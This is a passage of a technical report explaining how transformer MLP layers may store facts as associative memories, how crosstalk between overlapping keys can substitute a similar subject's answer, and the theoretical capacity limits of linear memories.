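# Crosstalk among facts stored in the MLP layers of language models

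## How an MLP layer can act as a memory for facts

A large language model can complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle" without consulting outside text. The answer comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers usually attribute much of this knowledge to one type of component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). One theory treats the MLP as an associative memory, a map from queries to answers in which all the stored pairs share the same weights. This sharing causes crosstalk, meaning that the output for one query also contains a little of the answers to others. Enough crosstalk could make a model replace the right answer with one that belongs to a different subject, so it is a possible explanation for familiar mistakes such as placing a building in the city of a similar building.

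In this literature, a fact maps a subject and a relation to one answer, such as (France, capital) to Paris. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2025) uses facts of this form and excludes relations with several right answers, such as the cities of France. This definition of knowledge is narrow but easy to test.

### The path of a question through the network

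Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a vector, its embedding, a list of d numbers. From then on every token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each layer of the network adds two things to it:

new stream = old stream + a + m

Here a is the output of attention and m is the output of the MLP. Attention is the only part that moves information from one position to another, and in a model that predicts text from left to right a position can draw only on itself and on earlier ones. The MLP works on each position separately. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinearity σ between them:

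h = σ(W₁x),  m = W₂h

The first matrix maps the incoming vector x to a longer one, σ acts on each entry separately (the simplest choice, ReLU, turns negative entries into zero), and the second matrix maps the result back to length d. The entries of h are the layer's neurons, and there are usually four times as many of them as there are dimensions in the stream. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied a model with d = 1,024 and 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 layers. At that ratio, each layer has 8d² weights in the MLP and 4d² in attention, so two thirds of the weights are in the MLPs, which is one weak reason to look for facts there. Newer models add a third matrix, whose output multiplies the hidden vector entry by entry.

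After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. Each score is the dot product of the final stream vector and that token's output vector, and the token with the highest score is the model's answer. The final vector can therefore contain some noise, as long as "Seattle" still scores higher than "Portland" and every other token. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) define storage in a similar way in *MLPs are Hebbians*. A memory stores a fact if its output for that fact scores higher with the right answer's vector than with any other. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest of the other scores, and a negative margin is an error.

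In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: Apple). They found roughly three steps. First, MLPs in the early layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. Next, attention carries the relation to the final position of the prompt. Finally, in later layers, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) retrieve the requested attribute from the subject's position.

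To test the first step, they projected the subject's vector onto the vocabulary, took the 50 strongest tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with about 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J for the plain average of the subject's token embeddings. To test the other steps, they blocked attention between positions. Blocking attention from the final position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. They found the last step, in which attention heads extract the attribute, in about 70% of predictions. The models answered all of these questions correctly, so the results describe successful recall, and an error might enter at any step.

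A key is the vector used to query the memory, and a value is the vector the memory should return, which points to the answer. Depending on word order, a key may represent a subject alone or a subject with a relation. In "Beats Music is owned by", the relation comes after the subject, and no position can access information from later ones. The MLPs at "Music" therefore have no information about the relation and can at best return a collection of facts about Beats Music. In "What is the capital of France?", the relation comes first, so the MLPs at "France" could respond to the subject and relation together.

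### Two readings of the same matrices

The 2020 paper by Geva and colleagues made each neuron a memory cell. One can write the output of the MLP as a sum over neurons:

m = Σᵢ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Row i of the first matrix is the key kᵢ, and column i of the second is the value vᵢ. (These are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.) Each key responds to some pattern in the incoming vector, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value the layer adds to the stream. The team sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons and showed human annotators the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. The annotators found a recurring pattern for every neuron, but the patterns were things like "ends with the word *substitutes*" or "about TV shows" rather than facts. In the upper layers, the token that scored highest under a value matched the next word of its key's strongest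 example in up to 3.5% of neurons, against 0.0004% by chance.

That is far above chance on a strict test, but the great majority of neurons still have no match. The same paper also reports data that fit poorly with the idea that each neuron stores one item. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, or about 400 to 2,000. A layer's output is usually a mixture, since in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

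Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, instead interpreted the whole hidden vector h, thousands of activations for one subject, as the key. They treated W₂ as a linear associative memory, an idea from neural-network papers of 1972, in which a single matrix brings W₂h as close as possible to the right value for all the stored pairs at once. To locate facts, they used a method they named causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, added noise to the subject's embeddings, and then put back internal states from the clean run to see which ones restored the right answer. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, and putting back attention outputs there recovered 1.6. They also overwrote single facts by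 changing one layer's W₂.

The two readings describe the same multiplication but differ in what counts as one stored item. In the first, a key is a row of weights, fixed once training ends, so a layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 items. In the second, a key is a pattern of activity across all the neurons, so the number of items need not match the number of neurons. The readings coincide only when each subject activates a single neuron of its own. Each fact then has its own column of W₂, and no fact can disturb another. Trained layers are far from this case, since hundreds of neurons are active on each input.

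Garcia and colleagues also object to the per-neuron reading because a memory that dedicates neurons to individual facts uses weights inefficiently and scales worse than trained models appear to. Researchers still use the per-neuron reading as a tool for interpretation, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer in these terms. The second reading is the useful one for studying crosstalk between facts.

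### Doubts about causal tracing

In GPT-J, tracing a fact to a layer barely helps predict how well overwriting it there will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that the model completes correctly. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the overwrite worked, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual layer for such edits, tracing results and overwriting success were slightly negatively correlated.

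Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with exposing the role of the MLPs at the last subject token. They argue that it shows where the network carries a piece of information during a run, but not where one should intervene to change it. This distinction makes sense because layers keep adding to the residual stream, so a state restored at layer 15 includes whatever the earlier layers put there.

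Rewording a question can also change the result. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring where models store facts, traces the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris to layer 16 with one prompt, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. This variation makes it hard to name a single layer, but it weakens the broader claim less, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could hold a given fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies tracing to four models and supports the results with two other methods, one that follows gradients and one that switches MLPs off. Both methods point to early-to-middle layers at the last subject token.

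*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that transformers usually have spare capacity and may keep the same information in several places, so a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism. The title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) suggests that this redundancy extends to factual retrieval.

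Other parts of a transformer can store facts too. The 2023 study by Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads that fetch the answer often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store a whole set of facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP, and that more storage in one can make up for less in the other. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a third option, in which the embeddings hold the facts and the MLP only selects among them. The evidence that MLPs play a large part in recall is fairly good, at least for models of up to 6 billion weights, which most of these experiments used, but the evidence that a given fact is stored in a given MLP is poor.

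### More facts than neurons

A hidden layer with 4,096 neurons can hold up to 4,096 mutually orthogonal keys. With orthogonal keys, a query for one fact would pick up nothing from the others. If the layer stores more than 4,096 facts, the keys cannot all be orthogonal, so some must overlap. Storing more items than there are dimensions is called superposition.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that very small networks can learn to represent more features, meaning properties that an input may or may not have, than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions. When most features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring corners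 are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one direction picks up about 31% of its neighbor. The network can tolerate this interference because two rare features seldom occur together and a ReLU can filter out small disturbances.

In n dimensions, at most n directions can be exactly orthogonal to one another, but the number that can be orthogonal to within a small tolerance grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size. This is why superposition lets a layer hold more facts than it has neurons. The key of each fact can be a pattern over many neurons, and each neuron can take part in many patterns. Nichani and colleagues describe their theoretical memory as a superposition in this sense, with far more facts than dimensions.

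It is less certain how much of this applies to real models, as Elhage and colleagues stress. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common in language models, and people often take them as a sign of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that perfectly orthogonal directions also produce such neurons when they are rotated away from the neurons' axes. Their definition therefore requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still read each item back to a stated accuracy, which is the condition a memory of facts depends on.

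Features in a toy network interfere with each other only when the same input contains them, whereas the facts stored in a weight matrix are all present on every query. When the model looks up the Space Needle's city, every other fact in the matrix contributes to the output in proportion to the overlap between its key and the Space Needle's key. ReLU activations are never negative, so real keys are not random directions. Any two subjects that activate the same neuron have keys with a positive overlap, and similar subjects presumably share more neurons.

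Across thousands of unrelated facts, these contributions might mostly cancel and leave faint noise, or they might add up in favor of one wrong answer. A table in the 2023 paper by Geva and colleagues includes the tokens that GPT-2 associates most strongly with Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia. Among them are Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Thailand and Bangkok. The Thai names might come from crosstalk, but texts about Southeast Asia mention all four places, so they might also reflect ordinary association. When facts that share weights interfere, what does the model output, and is it the answer for a similar subject?

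## How one stored fact disturbs another

The simplest way to keep many facts in one matrix is to turn each fact into a matrix of its own and add them all up. Two papers proposed this in 1972. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, presented it as an alternative to theories that likened memory to a hologram. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, wanted to explain how one group of neurons in the brain could learn to evoke a pattern in another. For p facts, where fact i has key kᵢ and value vᵢ, the matrix is

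W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₚkₚᵀ

Each term is a grid whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. In Anderson's model, these entries are the strengths of connections between neurons, and each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities of the two neurons it joins. The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested this kind of learning rule in 1949, so researchers call a matrix built this way a Hebbian memory.

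### Signal and crosstalk

Multiplying a single term by a query q gives (k · q)v, which is the stored value scaled by the overlap between key and query. (The overlap is the dot product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them.) The full matrix does this for all p facts at once. With the key of fact 1 as the query, the output is

Wk₁ = (k₁ · k₁)v₁ + (k₂ · k₁)v₂ + … + (kₚ · k₁)vₚ

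The first term is the signal, and the rest is the crosstalk, a word Kohonen already used for it. If all the keys are orthogonal, the crosstalk is zero.

Kohonen noted that crosstalk can have the same sign as the wanted output or the opposite one, so it does not always do harm. If a memory holds the facts that Lyon and Marseille are in France, both facts add to the output for France when the query is about Lyon. Crosstalk also lets a memory respond to queries it has never stored. *MeMo* (Zanzotto, Ruzzetti et al., 2025) builds a language model out of these matrices. In its simplest version, each key is a run of four tokens and each value is the token that follows. Once the matrix holds "physics" as the continuation of "in the mathematics and", it also returns "physics" for "in the mathematics or", with a weight of 0.75, because three of the four tokens match.

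*TANSAR* (2026), which proposes an editable memory to accompany a language model, attributes both the memory's ability to answer reworded questions and its crosstalk to correlated keys. Correlated keys also complicate deletion. Subtracting a fact's term from W removes that fact exactly, but weakens any other fact whose score it had raised. If the keys for Lyon and Marseille overlap by 0.8, deleting Marseille lowers France's score for Lyon from 1.8 to 1. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) recommends avoiding overlap by giving each fact an arbitrary address that has nothing in common with any other. This removes the crosstalk, but the memory can then no longer match a reworded question with the right fact unless another component first converts the question into the right address.

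Whether crosstalk causes an error depends on the margin, which Garcia and colleagues split in the same way as the output. For unit-length keys, the margin of the right answer v₁ over a competitor v_c is

margin = (v₁ − v_c) · v₁ + Σᵢ (kᵢ · k₁) × ((v₁ − v_c) · vᵢ)

where the sum runs over all facts except the first. Each term in the sum is a product of two overlaps, one between the keys and one between a stored value and the difference of the two answers. So a fact disturbs the comparison only if its key resembles the query and its value also favors one answer over the other. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) uses a similar product to describe what happens when further training adds new facts to a finished model. The new answer determines how large the disturbance is, and the overlap between keys determines which of the old facts receive it.

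### Two similar countries and 10,000 other facts

The numbers in this example were calculated for this report. A memory holds three facts: the capital of Latvia is Riga, the capital of Lithuania is Vilnius, and the author of *Don Quixote* is Cervantes. All vectors have length 1, and the three values are orthogonal. The keys for Latvia and Lithuania have a dot product of 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), and the key for *Don Quixote* is orthogonal to both.

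A query about Latvia gives Riga a score of 1, Vilnius 0.8 and Cervantes 0. The memory answers correctly with a margin of 0.2. Without the fact about Lithuania, the margin would have been 1, so storing one similar fact reduced it by four fifths.

Now suppose the memory holds the fact about Lithuania 1.5 times as strongly, as it might if the training text mentioned it more often. For the same query about Latvia, Riga still scores 1 but Vilnius scores 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so the memory gives Vilnius as the capital of Latvia. A query about Lithuania still returns Vilnius, by a wider margin than before, because Vilnius scores 1.5 and Riga 0.8. In general, a query returns the neighbor's answer when the neighboring fact is stronger than the queried one by a factor of more than 1 divided by the overlap. That threshold is 1.25 for the overlap of 0.8 here, 2 for an overlap of 0.5, and 10 for an overlap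 of 0.1.

For the third step, return to equal strengths and add N = 10,000 unrelated facts with random unit keys and values in d = 1,000 dimensions. Each of them shifts the difference between the scores of Riga and Vilnius by a small random amount, the product of two overlaps in the formula above. The overlap between keys has a standard deviation of 1/√d and the overlap with the difference of the two values has one of √(2/d), so their product has one of √2/d. The shifts are as often positive as negative and mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of N:

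noise on the difference = √(2N)/d = √20,000/1,000 ≈ 0.14

The margin is now 0.2 plus a random number with a standard deviation of 0.14. It is negative about 8% of the time, and the memory then returns Vilnius. For Cervantes to come first, random variation would have to close a gap of 1 instead of 0.2, which is about seven standard deviations. The same is roughly true of each of the 10,000 unrelated answers, so the chance that any of them comes first is less than one in a million.

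Neither Lithuania nor the unrelated facts would cause these errors alone. Without the unrelated facts, Riga would win by a safe margin of 0.2, and without Lithuania, almost no other answer could score higher than Riga. The unrelated facts add the noise, and similarity determines which wrong answer benefits from it.

The 8% is the share of such pairs in which the neighbor's answer scores higher than the correct one. It is not the chance of an error each time someone asks about Latvia. The matrix is fixed, so the same query always produces the same scores, and for those pairs the memory returns the same wrong answer every time.

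### How realistic the assumptions are

The size of the noise agrees with published results for random keys. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) scales the scores of a Hebbian memory so that those of wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1. The right answer's score then averages √(log p/α), where p is the number of facts, d is the dimension, and α is the load, p log p/d². This simplifies to d/√p, which is 10 for 10,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, the same ratio as a signal of 1 to a noise of 0.1 on a single score. The difference of two scores has √2 times as much noise. Anderson's formula for recognizing a stored pattern gives the same ratio when every neuron in one group connects to every neuron in the other.

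Giorlandino and colleagues also put the highest of p random scores at around √(2 log p) in these units, or about 4.3 for 10,000 facts. On the scale of the example, the highest-scoring unrelated answer reaches only about 0.43, while Vilnius starts at 0.8 before any noise. Their memory has only random keys, so no wrong answer in it starts with a raised score as Vilnius does.

Whether two keys in a trained model overlap by as much as 0.8 has to be measured. *Attention Is Not Retention* reports a cosine of about 0.7 for two statements about French cities, but it compares embeddings of whole sentences rather than keys inside an MLP. Anderson calculated that the chance of a random pattern falling within 45 degrees of a given one halves with every two neurons added, so it is negligible in 1,000 dimensions. If two keys do overlap by 0.8, which means they are 37 degrees apart, the cause is therefore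 something in the data or the training.

The assumption that unrelated contributions cancel is more doubtful. Anderson also relied on it, and justified it by assuming that the numbers in each pattern average zero. Since neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, he measured their activity as a deviation from a resting level. The keys of a ReLU layer have no such resting level, and their overlaps cannot be negative. Suppose 100 facts share the answer London, and each of their keys overlaps with the query by only 0.02. If the signs were random, these facts would typically shift London's score by about 0.2 in either direction. If all the overlaps are positive, they add 2, which is twice the signal. This crosstalk favors an answer that many subjects share, rather than the answer of the most similar subject. The plain sum does not subtract the common part of the keys or of the answers, but a layer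 can avoid the problem if training does so.

### Facts of unequal strength

Training stores some facts more strongly than others. According to *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps that reduce the error, leads to a weighted sum of value-times-key products rather than a plain one. Giorlandino and colleagues credit Nichani and colleagues with showing that one step of gradient descent on a simple loss yields exactly the plain sum when each fact counts once. A fact that appears three times as often in the data as another gets three times the weight in that same step. Repetition also increases a fact's weight in *MeMo*, where the scores approximate how often a continuation occurred. For the intermediate layers, Zanzotto and colleagues added a filter that stores each pair only once.

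A model that already predicts a common fact with near certainty changes little when it sees the fact again, whereas a fact it still gets wrong continues to cause large updates. A fact with 100 times as many mentions therefore does not necessarily end up 100 times as strong. The gap in strength narrows as training goes on, although a fact that appears only a handful of times may never catch up.

The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, also matters. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) compares gradient descent with Muon, a newer optimizer, on facts whose frequencies fall off steeply, as word frequencies do. A gradient matrix consists of separate directions with different strengths. Gradient descent keeps these strengths, while Muon in its exact form makes them all equal. If keys and values are orthogonal, each fact has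 its own direction, so a Muon step gives rare and common facts roughly equal weight.

*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) sorts facts into tiers by frequency, from common ones such as the link between Paris and France to rare ones such as the boiling point of thulium. Because it assumes orthogonal embeddings, which exclude crosstalk, its model can describe how fast each tier is learned but not whether a common fact displaces the answer to a rare one with a similar key. Whether it does depends on both the facts' frequency and the overlap between their keys. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) cites earlier work in which both affect the interference between stored associations.

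### Repairing the memory with least squares

A plain sum adds each fact without correcting any errors this causes in the outputs. In *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators*, Kohonen and Ruohonen (1973) instead chose the matrix that minimizes the total squared difference between outputs and correct values over all stored pairs. This least-squares memory returns every value perfectly if the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others, even if they are not orthogonal. Meng and colleagues treated W₂ as this type of memory.

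In the example with only Latvia and Lithuania, the least-squares matrix reads Riga along a new direction instead of along Latvia's key:

a = (k_Latvia − 0.8 k_Lithuania)/0.36

This direction has an overlap of 1 with Latvia's key and 0 with Lithuania's. A query with Latvia's exact key therefore gives Riga 1 and Vilnius 0. The unequal strengths from the second step also no longer matter, because the matrix can fit both facts exactly however often each appears.

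The repair works less well when the query is not exact. Let the query move in a straight line from Latvia's key to Lithuania's, with t as the fraction of the way it has gone:

q = (1 − t) k_Latvia + t k_Lithuania

The least-squares memory gives Riga a score of 1 − t and Vilnius a score of t, so its answer flips to Vilnius once the query is past the halfway point. The plain sum gives them scores of 1 − 0.2t and 0.8 + 0.2t, and its answer flips at the same point. Least squares makes the initial margin five times as large, but as the query drifts, the margin also shrinks five times as fast. The larger margin helps against noise that other parts of the network add to the output, but not against errors in the query. At the halfway point the query still has a cosine of 0.95 with Latvia's key, so even a quite accurate query can sit on the boundary.

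Queries in a transformer are never quite exact, because attention mixes in information from other tokens before they reach the MLP. To test how much this matters, Garcia and colleagues trained an attention-only transformer block, froze it, and inserted an MLP trained separately to store a set of facts. Each prompt contained one key among meaningless tokens, and the block had to produce the matching value. As they widened the MLP, its margins for exact keys turned positive first, and the accuracy of the whole block caught up only when the margins were clearly above zero. An MLP can therefore store every fact by the formal definition and still produce wrong values inside a transformer.

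Perfect recall also requires no more facts than dimensions, since more than d vectors of length d cannot be linearly independent. With more facts, least squares gives only the best compromise over all of them, and may barely improve the separation of a particular pair of neighbors. For the 10,000 random facts in the 1,000-dimensional memory, the same kind of calculation shows that least squares lowers the score of Vilnius relative to Riga only from 0.80 to about 0.77. The random keys fill all the dimensions about evenly, which leaves the matrix little freedom to separate two keys that point in nearly the same direction. A separate problem is how many facts a matrix can hold when training only has to rank the right answer first, instead of reproducing its vector.

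### Substitution and blending

In every step of the example, the memory outputs a vector that mixes Riga and Vilnius. The answer is still one city or the other because a language model picks the token with the highest score, a rule Kohonen suggested in 1972 for sorting patterns into classes. When crosstalk causes an error under this rule, the error is a nearest-neighbor substitution, in which the model gives a real answer that belongs to a similar subject.

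Models often pick the next token at random, weighted by probability, so the neighbor's answer can appear even when the margin is positive. If the model multiplies the scores of 1 and 0.8 by ten before converting them into probabilities, and no other answer competes, it outputs Riga 88% of the time and Vilnius 12%. These errors vary from one attempt to the next, unlike the fixed errors in the third step.

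Memories whose output can be any vector behave differently, because storing two patterns can create a third possible output. Hoover, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy*, study a memory that assigns a number, called energy, to each possible state. From any starting point, the state moves to lower energy until it reaches a local minimum, which is the output. Each stored pattern influences only the states within a fixed radius of it. If two patterns are more than one radius apart but less than two, their regions overlap, and a new minimum forms exactly halfway between them. Both original patterns remain retrievable.

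Two patterns are enough to create such a mixture, so these mixtures are not a sign that the memory is too full. In a test with 40 small photographs, which the team first compressed into 256 numbers each, the new minima decoded into plausible pictures that were not among the originals, though many were blurry. The team compares these minima to language model hallucinations because, in both, stored items interfere and the system settles on something that looks meaningful but matches none of them.

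The comparison is an analogy, because the experiments used images and artificial data rather than language models. It also fits poorly with questions that have one short answer, since the point halfway between the vectors for Riga and Vilnius is not a third city, and the model has to choose from its list of possible outputs. Longer answers can mix facts more easily because they involve more choices. A name may take several tokens, each a separate choice, and a paragraph about a person involves dozens. If the model draws only some of the details from a similar person, the paragraph can combine two people's lives even though each detail is true of one of them.

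## How many facts a linear memory can hold

Least squares can reproduce up to d facts exactly with a d-by-d matrix, but the matrix can hold far more if the right answer only has to rank first.

Theorists study the exact limit on a simplified task. There are p facts, each with its own key and its own answer, and all the vectors are random lists of Gaussian numbers with a length of about 1. A matrix W stores the facts if, for every fact i and every other answer j,

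vᵢ · Wkᵢ > vⱼ · Wkᵢ

For 10,000 facts, this requires about 100 million comparisons, and the memory fails if any one of them fails. The capacity is the largest number of facts, p, for which some matrix passes every comparison, regardless of how that matrix is found.

### Why capacity grows with the square of d

Giorlandino and colleagues estimate the limit from the probability that a random matrix recalls every fact. Such a matrix ranks the right answer first for any one fact with probability 1/p. If the facts were independent, it would do so for all p facts with probability (1/p)ᵖ, which equals e^(−p log p). Adjusting the matrix's d² numbers can compensate for this low probability until p log p reaches a constant multiple of d². The limit is therefore a fixed value of the load, p log p/d².

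The logarithm comes from competition among the wrong answers. Recall that in a Hebbian memory the signal is about 1 and the wrong scores have a standard deviation of √p/d. The chance that a Gaussian number lies more than t standard deviations above its average falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among p wrong scores, about p × e^(−t²/2) exceed that height, and this number drops to one at t = √(2 log p). The highest wrong score is therefore near √(2 log p) × √p/d. Setting it equal to the signal gives

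√(2p log p)/d = 1, or p log p/d² = 1/2

The bar rises slowly. Going from 10,000 competitors to a million raises it only from 4.3 standard deviations to 5.3.

Older memory models hold far fewer items because they have to return a whole pattern number by number. The best-known of them, the Hopfield network, holds about 0.14d patterns. According to Nichani and colleagues, a linear memory's capacity scales with d² rather than d because it chooses each answer from a fixed list.

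### From a first bound to an exact limit

Theorem 1 of Nichani and colleagues established this growth for random keys and distinct answers. It guarantees that, with high probability, the Hebbian memory reads every fact correctly once d² exceeds an unspecified constant times p(log p)⁴. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) note the fourth power in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. Even if the constant were 1, the theorem would guarantee only about 600 facts in 1,000 dimensions, fewer than orthogonal keys allow, so it is little help in estimating the actual capacity. Nichani and colleagues also trained matrices on ever more facts and recorded the largest set that each could read with at least 99% accuracy. The required d² grew in proportion to p log p rather than p(log p)⁴.

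In 2026, two groups independently arrived at the constant, putting the limit at a load of 1/2, as in the rough estimate above. Barnfield and colleagues first conjectured this limit and then proved it in a revision dated August 2026. As p and d grow, some matrix almost certainly stores all the facts if the load stays below 1/2, and almost certainly none does if the load stays above it.

The second half of that claim covers every possible training method, so the proof must rule out every matrix W. Barnfield and colleagues look for positive weights, one for each comparison, that make the weighted sum of all the margins zero whatever W is. If such weights exist, no W can make all the margins positive. They show that these weights almost always exist above a load of 1/2.

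Giorlandino and colleagues gave each key its own random list of answers, because facts that all share one list are hard to analyze together. In this decoupled version, the facts are independent. The team then calculated what share of all matrices satisfies every comparison, using the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is usually right but not rigorous. The successful matrices form a cone, which narrows as the load grows and closes at 1/2. In simulations with up to 150 dimensions, the accuracy of the decoupled memory followed that of the original almost exactly.

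The team has since proved the decoupled limit too. Both groups say that AI systems helped with their proofs and that they checked the results. The two different methods and the simulations agree, which is a further reason to trust the number.

### Why the plain sum holds less

The Hebbian memory reaches its limit at a load of 1/8. It fails at a lower load than the best matrix because crosstalk also changes the scores of right answers, raising some and lowering others. The standard deviation of the noise is σ = √p/d.

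1. The right scores average 1 and vary from fact to fact with standard deviation σ.
2. The lowest of the p right scores is therefore about 1 − σ√(2 log p).
3. The strongest competitor of that unlucky fact scores about σ√(2 log p), as for any other fact.
4. The fact survives if 1 − σ√(2 log p) is larger than σ√(2 log p), which means that σ√(2 log p) must be less than 1/2.
5. Squaring both sides gives 2p log p/d² < 1/4, or a load below 1/8.

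Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum succeeds below this load and state that this threshold cannot be improved. The threshold is for reading every fact correctly, including the one with the worst crosstalk, and a typical fact remains readable up to a load of about 1/2. With 20,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions, a load of 0.2, the same Gaussian approximation predicts that the Hebbian memory misreads well under 1% of them. The memory therefore makes only a few errors at first when the load exceeds its capacity.

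To see how a better matrix changes the scores, Giorlandino and colleagues trained memories with 150 dimensions at loads of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.2. At all three loads, the scores of wrong answers kept the bell-shaped distribution that random crosstalk produces. Training moved only the scores of right answers, into the upper tail of that distribution. The theory predicts that, below capacity, these scores gather just above the highest score among p competitors. In the experiments, their spread widened markedly once the load exceeded capacity. In a Hebbian memory, by contrast, the scores of right answers always vary as much as those of wrong ones.

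The plain sum gives every fact the same weight, even though crosstalk helps some facts and hurts others. A better matrix can give more weight to the facts that crosstalk hurts. Barnfield and colleagues use this idea to prove that a load near 1/2 is possible. They set aside some of the coordinates, build a plain sum in the rest, and find the facts whose margins are too small. They store those facts again in the reserved coordinates, each with enough weight to make up its shortfall. The construction is meant for the proof rather than for practical use. The reserved share of the coordinates shrinks toward zero as p grows, but so slowly that it is still about three quarters for 46,500 facts.

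The best linear memory scores each right answer above the wrong ones, although crosstalk still affects the wrong answers' scores. Near capacity, the margin is narrow. The theorems assume that every query exactly matches a key. Attention in a transformer produces slightly wrong queries, so the usable capacity there must be lower.

### The numbers for 1,000 dimensions

A matrix with 1,000 dimensions has a million entries. The formulas give the following limits.

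| Memory | Largest load | Facts | Weights per fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hebbian memory | 0.125 | 13,200 | 76 |
| Best matrix of rank 250 | 0.31 | 30,000 | 17 |
| Best matrix of rank 500 | 0.46 | 43,000 | 23 |
| Best matrix of any rank | 0.50 | 46,500 | 21.5 |

The two middle rows describe a pair of matrices with a narrower layer between them, 250 or 500 numbers wide, and no nonlinearity. The rank is the number of independent directions that pass through the narrow layer. Halving it from 1,000 to 500 lowers the largest load by only 8%, because the weaker half of the directions in the best full matrix contributes little. Giorlandino and colleagues proved these limits for the decoupled memory. They also showed that the original memory can reach the same loads, but it is not known whether it can exceed them.

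A wider hidden layer does not help a linear memory, because without the nonlinearity, an MLP's two matrices would multiply out to a single d-by-d matrix with the same limit of 1/2.

These figures are limits for very large p and d, and real memories approach them slowly. At the sizes that both groups simulated, trained matrices held more facts than the formula allows. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction:

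d² ≈ p(2 log p − 3 log log p)

Simulations at seven sizes gave an estimate of −2.97 for the factor in front of log log p, close to the predicted −3. For 1,000 dimensions, the corrected formula gives about 67,000 facts instead of 46,500. The formula still omits smaller terms, so both figures are rough, and it is safest to say only that the memory can hold some tens of thousands of facts.

### Losing first place but staying on the shortlist

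A fact may still be partly readable even if the right answer doesn't score highest. Barnfield and colleagues also studied a looser criterion, in which the right answer must score higher than the average of its k strongest competitors. This guarantees that it ranks among the top k. The criterion is sensible for a memory in the middle of a network, since later layers can select from those k candidates.

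The looser criterion removes the logarithm, so the number of facts can grow in direct proportion to the number of weights. Let k be a fixed share r of all the answers, and let κ be the average of the top share r of a standard Gaussian distribution. The limit is then

p/d² = 1/[(1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κφ(κ)]

where Φ(κ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below κ, and φ(κ) is the height of the bell curve at κ. Below this limit, all but a vanishing share of the facts meet the criterion. With r = 1%, κ is about 2.67 and the limit is 0.123 facts per weight. A matrix with 1,000 dimensions could then hold about 123,000 facts, nearly three times as many as under the strict criterion.

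The shortlist in that case has 1,230 entries, which is too many for a final answer, but it could still be useful if another part of the network can restrict the candidates to the right type. For example, if the answer must be a capital city, there are only about 200 candidates. If wrong capitals are no more likely than other wrong answers to score well, at most about two of them would rank above the right one.

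Training matters even more here than it does for first place. At 0.28 facts per weight, seven times the load at which first place becomes impossible for all facts, the theory predicts that a memory trained on the looser criterion ranks nearly every right answer above about 95% of its competitors. Simulations with 600 dimensions closely matched this prediction. In a Hebbian memory with as many facts, the typical right answer ranks slightly higher, at about the 97th percentile, but for the worst-ranked 5% of facts, at least 40% of the wrong answers score higher than the right one.

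### When some facts are far more common

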